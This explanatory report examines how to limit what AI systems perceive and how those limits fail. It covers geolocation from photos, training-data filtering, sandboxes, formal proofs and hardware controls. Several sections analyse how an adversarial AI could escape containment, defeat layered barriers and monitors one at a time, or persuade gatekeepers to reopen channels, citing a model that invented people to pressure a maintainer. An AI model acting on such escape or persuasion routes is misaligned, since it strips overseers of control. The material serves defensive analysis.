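A model can sometimes infer where a photo was taken from the scenery, even without the photo's location data. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models that accept images could identify locations. The models reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling those on social media but did poorly on generic street views.

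*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, locating 525 outdoor photos from around the world with no location data, famous landmarks or anything else that directly identified the place. Gemini 3 Flash, guided through the task in stages, placed 25.7% of the photos within one kilometre of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. Broad features such as climate and vegetation mostly narrowed the answer to a region, while precise answers depended more on small local details.

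The researchers then used a model to edit a few of these details so that they suggested a different, plausible place. The share of photos placed within a kilometre fell considerably, to 3.8%, and the pictures still looked much the same. Attacks designed with the defence in mind recovered some of the lost accuracy. The owner also has to edit the photo before anyone else receives it, so the method can't help with pictures already online.

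A system can also infer a photo's location from signs of who took it. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a standard set of street images for testing location finders and found that 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training data. One photographer's pictures often share a camera, habits and a region. When the researchers made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets, the top specialised method's accuracy at naming the right country fell from 74% to 47%, because much of its earlier success had come from recognising the photographer rather than the place.

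The change did not affect general-purpose models because they had no such reference collection. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right country for 58% of the images and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 66%, which put them ahead of the specialised methods. Researchers had used these images for years to measure one kind of information without noticing how much of another kind they contained. An owner who inspects her photos to decide which ones her assistant may see is unlikely to notice more than those researchers did.

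### Filtering what a model learns

Training is also a channel, and a developer can limit it by removing material from the training data. The owner's assistant could connect her pharmacy's e-mails with a diagnosis only if it had learned what the tablets treat. Without training data on the drug, it could infer much less from the e-mails.

Removing explicit statements of a fact may not prevent a system from inferring it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed place called "City 50337". One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around a known city, but several distances together determine its location. The fine-tuned model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food, with none of the documents in its input and without writing out any reasoning.

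In a similar test, models trained on individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased. These abilities were unreliable, especially in the weaker model and for complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so current models plausibly do better still, though the result doesn't establish this.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a larger scale. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to keep them from learning certain hazardous knowledge of biology. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a trained classifier then decided which flagged documents to keep for the last phase of training. The stricter version used the keyword list alone and removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase.

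The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, with no noticeable decline in general abilities. Filtering was also harder to undo than safeguards added after training, which usually failed within several hundred steps of further training on unwanted material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. This makes sense because the later safeguards suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has much less to recover.

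Supplying the material in the prompt largely removes the protection. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. A search tool could have the same effect. In the owner's case, the assistant that never learned about her tablets could read about them in the leaflet that the pharmacy attached.

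An additional training method that disrupts a model's internal handling of the unwanted subject did prevent the models from using the summaries. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore limits what a model knows before a task, but the developer still has to control what information it receives during the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can benefit companies that run models on their own servers, which could keep the removed material in a separate database and let the model draw on it only for trusted users.

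The models in this study were small by current standards. It is unclear whether a frontier model could piece together the removed facts from the roughly 90% of documents that remain, and the result with the unnamed city gives some reason to test it.

### When a system can act

The inequality assumes that the observations are fixed before the processing starts. A system that can act may use its first observation *O*₁ to choose an action that produces a second, *O*₂. Its total information about the secret is then

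I(*S*; *O*₁, *O*₂) = I(*S*; *O*₁) + I(*S*; *O*₂ | *O*₁),

and the last term can be as large as all the uncertainty that remained. The inequality still holds for everything the system has collected by the end. It no longer gives a useful ceiling at the start, because the system's own choices determine what it will collect.

In the motion sensor example, one reading gives the assistant 0.53 bits of information. If it can also ask over the hall loudspeaker whether anybody wants the heating on, a reply shows that somebody is home. Asking this ordinary question lets the assistant receive more information, even if it wasn't trying to find out who was home.

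Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot whose operator had secretly instructed it to learn users' personal details. After each message, the chatbot updated its guesses about the user and chose its next question to narrow them down. It could therefore prompt the user for missing information, whereas the models in the main Reddit test had only what people had already written.

Web access can also let an agent recover information that was removed from its input. Lermen and colleagues gave agents written profiles of 338 Hacker News users, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and let them search the web. The agents correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the identifications they made were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The agents used details in the profiles to decide what to search for, then found the names on web pages, where they had not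 been removed.

A developer can restore a cap on how much a system can learn by restricting its actions. If the system may ask only *n* yes-or-no questions and receives nothing else, the answers give it at most *n* bits. This resembles Lampson's cap on the rate of a leak, and it holds no matter how well the system chooses its questions. But the cap has to be small to be useful, because 33 yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to single out one person among eight billion, and a single web page can contain far more information than that.

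## How the limits hold up against more capable or hostile systems

A system that receives only *n* yes-or-no answers learns at most *n* bits, however capable it is. Few other limits have such a fixed maximum. Most depend on some part working correctly, and which part matters most depends on how the system is assumed to behave. A careless system finds gaps by accident, an attacker directs a misled system to them, and an adversarial system searches for them.

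### What would have to fail first

For each limit, the table lists the first thing that would have to fail for the system to receive something its owner meant to withhold.

| Limit | Careless system | Misled system | Adversarial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor cutoff | The owner's memory, if she forgets the switch | The owner's judgment, if an attacker's message gets her to turn the sensor on | The owner's judgment, if the system talks her into reconnecting it |
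| Air gap | The inventory of links, if one is missing | The check on incoming files, and then the inventory of links | The staff who carry files and connect equipment |
| Access check in a TEE or on a separate chip | The access rules | The access rules, if they allow more than the task needs | The software or firmware that runs the check |
| Permission or sandbox | The list of shared folders and permitted actions | The same list, if it allows more than the task needs | The kernel or hypervisor, through an unknown flaw |
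| Refusal | The model's attention to the instruction during a long task | The model's ability to tell its user's instructions from other text | Nothing, because the limit consists of the model's cooperation |

Most of the weak points listed for careless and misled systems are people, lists and settings. A flawless firewall would not have kept Anthropic's models off the internet in the first half of 2026, because the settings left the connection open. Code quality matters most in the last column, where the sandbox's weak point changes from a list someone wrote to a large program that nobody has fully checked. The entries for the sensor cutoff change least across the columns.

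A developer usually doesn't know whether a system is adversarial, so an instruction is still worth giving, even though it adds nothing if the system is adversarial.

### Capability and hostility

People often speak of "more dangerous" models as if capability and hostility rose together. They are separate, and a simple product shows how they combine:

P(breach) = P(the system tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries).

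A more capable model may well try to get past its limits less often, because it follows complicated instructions better and is harder to fool. In the tests of CaMeL with several agents, for example, no planted instruction succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without protection. But the same skills make any attempt more likely to succeed, because a model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding flaws in a sandbox.

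Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model tries to cross a boundary in 10% of runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. A newer model tries in 1% of runs and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. The older model crosses the boundary in 0.1% of runs and the newer one in 0.5%. A tester who counted only attempts would report a tenfold improvement, even though successful crossings had become five times as common.

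A limit can affect whether a model tries to get around it or whether the model succeeds if it tries. If an instruction is the only barrier, a model that tries will succeed, so the limit holds only if the model doesn't try. If a microphone's wire is broken, a model has almost no chance of getting around that through software, so its intentions hardly matter. A sandbox falls between these cases, and the chance of getting around it rises as models improve.

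Testing can't establish P(the system tries) for a hostile system, because such a system has a reason to behave well while it is being watched. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) notes that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. A cautious developer therefore assumes the system will try, setting this probability to 1, and checks whether the barrier would still hold.

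### The argument against trusting virtual machines

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. The 2016 paper asks how researchers could safely test one whose motives they don't know. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, developed the idea and made an argument about virtual machines and sandboxes that runs roughly like this:

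1. Every major product they looked up in a public register of software flaws had had critical ones within the previous two years.
2. New flaws kept appearing at a rate that suggested many more remained.
3. People could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for people to find.
4. A smarter-than-human system could look for the others, so there is no reason to think any of these products would hold against one, or ever will.

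The argument is weak where it infers a large stock of hidden flaws from the steady rate of discoveries, because programmers also add new flaws as they add code. If new code accounts for most of the discoveries, a developer could freeze a small sandbox, stop adding features and search it until no more flaws were found. If the existing code already hides many flaws, freezing it helps much less. The register is consistent with either explanation.

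Babcock and colleagues argued in a 2016 paper that an air gap is not enough to contain an AGI. A laboratory can physically disconnect a system, but this does not stop the system from tampering with the test results, the monitoring software or the hardware, and tampering can open an input channel. In their view, a container should also prevent the system from reading deleted files in a disk's free space and from storing information between tests, which an air gap does not do. An air gap can also fail when developers add a connection to get around a technical problem, and radio emissions from the machine might carry messages out.

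Neither paper concludes that containment is useless. The 2017 paper treats it as a tool for testing systems until researchers have made them safe in a more lasting way, and sorts the measures into three levels by cost. *Light* containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is cheap enough for ordinary use. *Medium* containment, such as specialised hardware, adds noticeable costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude. *Heavy* containment should hold against a superintelligence, but severely restricts what researchers can do. One heavy measure lets the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions and shuffles the answers before anyone reads them.

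One of the paper's light measures limits what the system can perceive by withholding information that would help it escape, such as manuals for the software it runs on or personal details about the researchers. Security specialists usually dislike defences that depend on secrecy, but Babcock and colleagues reply that here the researchers control everything the system learns from. That was more plausible in 2017, when the available example was a program that played Atari games. A language model trained on much of the web has probably read a lot about virtual machines, including both of these papers. Filtering the training data could restore some of the advantage, though a developer who wants the model to help with programming can hardly remove everything about operating systems.

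### What AI has done to the supply of flaws

By 2026, the stronger bug finder in this argument already existed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. The work it describes, a collaboration with the company Theorem, also gives some evidence about the bugs that remain undiscovered. It used open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continually feeds programs generated inputs and watches for crashes, a method called *fuzzing*. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including some that let data overflow the memory set aside for it.

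Some of these bugs had gone undetected for years, as one would expect if many remain to be found. Babcock and colleagues had assumed that a smarter machine would attack the system while people fixed it, but Claude was working for the defenders and prepared fixes for the bugs it found.

Fuzzing works best on bugs that make a program crash, but the bugs that matter most for a permission often don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, which rarely triggers anything that automated tools detect. If a file check wrongly returns "allow", for example, nothing crashes and the assistant receives the clinic letter. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best, so neither defenders nor attackers need an elaborate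 system to look for them.

It is hard to say in general whether attackers or defenders gain more from this. A defender can search for flaws before the sandbox goes into use, with the source code and as many runs as the budget allows, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. In frontier testing, the defender is at a further disadvantage because when a laboratory first runs its most capable model, only weaker models have vetted the sandbox around it.

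### AI-written proofs

A proof avoids this race because it covers every input, not just those somebody tried. If a theorem rules out memory errors, even a cleverer attacker can't find one, as long as the theorem describes the real program. The obstacle used to be labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, as follows:

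1. They took an existing fuzz test and turned it into a formal statement, that for every input under 64 megabytes the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement.
3. The core of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, verified every step.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries and that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, which is too many for a person to read. It gives a figure of some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction.

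Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is among the best uses for language models because a model's mistakes don't matter if a checker catches them. The same reasoning applies to a hostile model that writes the proof for its own sandbox. It could not get a false step past a sound checker, so it would do better to tamper with the statement being proved.

The seL4 team proved that the kernel does exactly what its specification describes for every input, but for most of the 123 libraries, the theorem is only that certain entry points don't crash. A program can satisfy that theorem and still give the wrong answer every time. In a few cases Claude proved more, including that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, matches the published standard.

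The most relevant proof for perception limits, which predates all of this, is of *information flow security*. *The seL4 verification project*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists it among its results. Roughly, it means that programs on the kernel can't pass information to one another except where the policy allows it. For the household assistant, this would rule out a whole class of ways the clinic letter could reach it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 trial in which an autonomous helicopter with seL4-based software flew over Arizona under cyberattack. The verified software protected the helicopter, though the attackers were people using the tools of the time.

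Ordinary agents run on Linux or a commercial hypervisor. Both are far larger than seL4 and do many things at once on several processor cores, whereas the programs in the Anthropic work run a single thread. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends machine-checked proof to a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family in most servers. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V. This is progress towards verifying the machines people use, but the proof does not cover Linux itself.

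Babcock and colleagues are still right about the products most developers rely on. Their stronger claim, that no sandbox will ever withstand a smarter-than-human system, looks less certain than it did. In 2017, building a formally verified sandbox took a team of specialists many years. If verification keeps getting easier, the main question will be what the proof covers.

### What a proof leaves out

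Trustworthy Systems warns in *The Proof*, its account of the original seL4 result, that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". What is stated can differ from what is meant in at least three places.

**The specification may be wrong.** *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a study of models that translate mathematics into formal language. The researchers deliberately supplied the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One model translated the claim with *x* as a natural number. The false claim then became a provable theorem, because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 and anything follows from a condition that never holds.

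A perception limit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a theorem states that whenever the owner marks a folder "private" and the assistant runs under its own account, the assistant receives nothing from the folder. If the assistant always runs under the owner's account, the theorem is still true, because its condition is never met, but it doesn't protect the folder. A more ordinary mistake would be to specify the folder and forget the copy of the letter in the owner's downloads.

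Such errors are common when models write the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite one agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile but translated only 60.5% faithfully. In a benchmark on real software, models' specifications scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. One specification was essentially copied from a research paper on the protocol and had little to do with the program the model was given. Tolmach and Klaus sell verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the figures come from other researchers.

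Comparing a program with an existing implementation can expose a bad specification with little effort, though it can't prove the specification right. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows Python's rules. The team then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs, and OpenNET reports that the results matched 99.95% of the time. The 850 or so mismatches were known edge cases.

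**The hardware may not behave as the proof assumes.** Every proof about software relies on a model of the processor. The seL4 project has removed the assumption that the compiler is correct, but its proof still assumes that the kernel runs on a correctly working machine. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had already used a web script to corrupt a computer's memory by triggering hardware faults, which no theorem about the script would have ruled out. Processor models also commonly omit timing, which many side channels depend on.

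**The proof usually doesn't cover the configuration.** A verified kernel enforces whatever access rights somebody gives it. If two companies misunderstand each other and leave a route to the internet open, the model can use it even though the proof is still valid. Software can also check whether a configuration permits any route from a machine to the outside, but this check relies on an inventory of the equipment that somebody has to keep up to date.

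Some people in the field have become careful about how they advertise proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) describes how his firm began rewriting its documentation to state exactly what it had verified and what it had assumed. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but says that hearing a system is "formally verified" doesn't fill him with confidence. A buyer can reasonably ask for the theorem and its assumptions in plain language before paying extra for a verified system.

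### The case for hardware limits

Software proofs depend on hardware, and in *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending the guarantee to the hardware itself. They argued that no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They therefore want AI systems to run on hardware that runs a program only after checking a proof that the program meets a given specification. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but checking it is quick, so a simple, trusted device could supervise a much more intelligent machine. They expected AI to write the proofs.

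The 2026 results support that last expectation better than most people would have guessed in 2023, but they support the rest of the plan less. A theorem about a chip covers only its design, so someone still has to show that the factory built the chip to that design and that nobody has altered it since.

Hardware limits on perception are appealing because a developer doesn't need to predict how capable the system will become. An AI system acts through software, and software can only do what the circuits permit. If no wire runs from the microphone to the processor, no instruction can fetch the sound.

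But *A Survey of Hardware Improvements to Secure Program Execution*, by Zhao, Shuang and colleagues, observes that hardware is widely believed to offer superior security, although comprehensive study of it has long been missing. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, has raised doubts about *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, features built into AI chips that would let governments or others verify or restrict the chips' use. Much of his concern also applies to microphones.

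Flaws in hardware can be harder to repair than flaws in software, because a flaw in the circuits stays until someone replaces the chip, while a program's maker can send out an update within days. After the physical attacks of 2025, Intel reportedly indicated that no update could fix the relevant part of its current processors, whereas AMD could repair the Fabricked flaw with new firmware.

AMD could do so because the faulty part was firmware, which the maker, and sometimes an intruder, can replace. Much of what companies sell as hardware enforcement is also firmware. The trade-off is that if the maker can correct something remotely, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen signing key could also weaken it remotely.

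Limits built into a processor also require trust in its maker. An owner can open a laptop and follow the wire from a switch, but she can't inspect a processor with billions of transistors, and few governments could do it thoroughly. Resistance to tampering is incomplete too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which favours such mechanisms, still lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

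These objections apply mostly to complicated hardware. A microphone switch has almost nothing in it to patch, and a buyer can check it with a torch and a screwdriver. Its strength comes more from its simplicity, which is Anderson's third requirement, than from being hardware. This suggests that permanent circuits suit yes-or-no decisions that will never need to change, such as whether the microphone has power. A decision about which e-mails an assistant may read will need correcting, so it belongs in software or firmware, with a proof of correctness if possible.

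### The mathematics behind attestation

Attestation also depends on cryptography. Intel and AMD sign their attestations with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Someone who could forge these signatures could make any machine look trustworthy, and inspecting the software would not reveal the forgery.

NIST published the curves in 2000, and each prime-field curve in the set comes from a starting number, or *seed*, that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. This worried some people, because the agency might have tried many seeds to find one that produced a secretly weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) shows that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the current time.

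Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reimplemented the procedure to confirm it and considers the finding a reason for more confidence in the curves. The known rules accept roughly twice as many seeds as NIST published, so an unidentified rule or quirk of the program must have discarded the others, though a factor of two would give a saboteur very little freedom in choosing seeds.

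The discovery explains where the curves came from but provides no way to forge a signature, so it doesn't weaken attestation. Anthropic says nobody needs to do anything differently.

ECDSA's security rests on the unproven assumption that no one can find an efficient way to solve a certain mathematical problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve it efficiently, and chips with permanent ECDSA keys would then be hard to fix, for the reason just given about repairs. Key theft is the nearer threat. TEE.fail obtained a signing key from a machine without solving the mathematical problem.

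### The arithmetic of layers

If every barrier has some weakness, a developer can put several in a row. Babcock and colleagues recommend this, with barriers of different kinds, because sandboxes of the same kind tend to have the same limitations.

Take three layers, each of which fails in one run out of 100. These rates are invented. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

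of runs, or one in a million. Over the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, one would expect

141,006 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.14

joint failures, so most likely none at all.

Now suppose that one mistake can disable all three layers at once. Perhaps the same script configures them, and in one run out of 10,000 it contains an error. The expected number of joint failures from this cause alone is

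141,006 × 0.0001 ≈ 14.

The shared mistake is a hundred times rarer than a failure of any single layer, but it causes a hundred times as many breaches as all the independent failures combined. A fourth layer configured by the same script would reduce the total from about 14.2 to 14.1. Having a second team check the script would probably prevent far more breaches.

Real mistakes also cluster, because a wrong setting stays wrong until someone notices. An average of 14 could mean several months with few or no open connections, followed by a week in which hundreds of runs have one.

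A set of layers fails only if every layer fails, but a single layer fails if any necessary part of it does. Singh and colleagues' rule for evidence fits the single layer: a claim about a system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If a sandbox has a proved kernel but a hastily written list of shared folders, it deserves about as much trust as the list.

All this assumes that failures are accidental, but an adversarial system can choose where to attack and try again. Stacking layers loses most of its benefit if the system can keep its place after breaking each one. Suppose that each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success, again an invented figure. Getting through all three layers in one go would take a million attempts on average. If the system can break them one at a time, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 altogether.

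Detection can bring it back. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that monitors catch a failed attempt and stop the system for good. The chance of getting through one layer before being caught is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *d*),

and the chance of getting through three is the cube of that.

| Share of failed attempts that monitors catch | Chance of getting through one layer | Chance of getting through all three |
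|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | About 1 in 130,000 |
| 10% | 9.2% | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 1% | 50.3% | About 1 in 8 |

The bottom row is plausible. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its most serious incident. That figure is a share of actions, not of failed attempts, and a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can't stop the actions it flags. The formula assumes that the monitor is as likely to notice the tenth attempt as the first. A system that learns what sets off the alarm would do better than the table suggests, which is why Babcock and colleagues want the alarms placed where the system can't study them.

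### The people who can reconnect a channel

Every limit has someone who can lift it. The owner can turn the microphone switch back on, an engineer can add a firewall rule, and a company can replace the offline web with live access. A hostile system that can't break a barrier may try to get the person in charge to lift it.

The classic evidence that a confined AI could persuade people to release it is informal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the AI in conversations with volunteers who played its gatekeepers. He persuaded some of them to release him, although they stood to lose money by it. Babcock and colleagues note that other people later repeated the result. These role-playing games don't show how often a trained operator would give in, because the players were enthusiasts and a release would not have caused a disaster, but they make it hard to maintain that nobody would.

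One case from 2026 is encouraging. In the UK test, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who still refused. But the maintainer had good reason to be suspicious of strangers offering code, and an engineer who has worked with a helpful model for months may be less wary.

Babcock and colleagues think the problem is easier in one respect, because only a few people need to deal with a confined system directly, and a laboratory can select and train them. But those few would face very clever trickery, and a request might also reach someone outside the group who doesn't realise that plugging in a cable matters. The 2016 paper suggests that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system.

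Requiring several people to agree is the usual safeguard. Under Guillotine, the proposed design with separate chips, five of seven administrators must consent before the isolation is relaxed. If a system had an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator, it would persuade five or more about once in 5,700 attempts. But as with layers of protection, these chances may not be independent, because all seven may read the same persuasive report or have the same boss.

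A system may not need to persuade anyone to relax its limits, because a connected system is more useful. The assistant with no microphone can't set a timer, and one with no mailbox can't find the appointment. An owner who deals with this inconvenience every day will be inclined to relax the limit, and she may never see the harm it prevents. Companies are under even more pressure to relax limits. Babcock and colleagues predicted in 2017 that developers in a race would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind, and that researchers would break something important for security if a container got in their way. Anthropic was under much the same pressure when it chose the more usable version of Mythos 5, which had less practice at stopping, although that decision was about training rather than access.

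Manipulation is hard to recognise when a system asks for more access. An honest assistant might say "I could answer that if I had access to your e-mail" because it is true and helpful, but a hostile one would say the same thing, and the owner can't tell them apart from the sentence alone. She can decide beforehand, when no task is waiting, which channels she would reopen and for how long, and set them to close automatically. A laboratory can do this more formally by writing down what evidence would justify a new connection and giving the decision to people who don't depend on the system's output. How long OpenAI keeps its models off the live internet during training will depend on who decides that its security is strong enough, and on how much the company is losing by then to rivals whose models can still browse.
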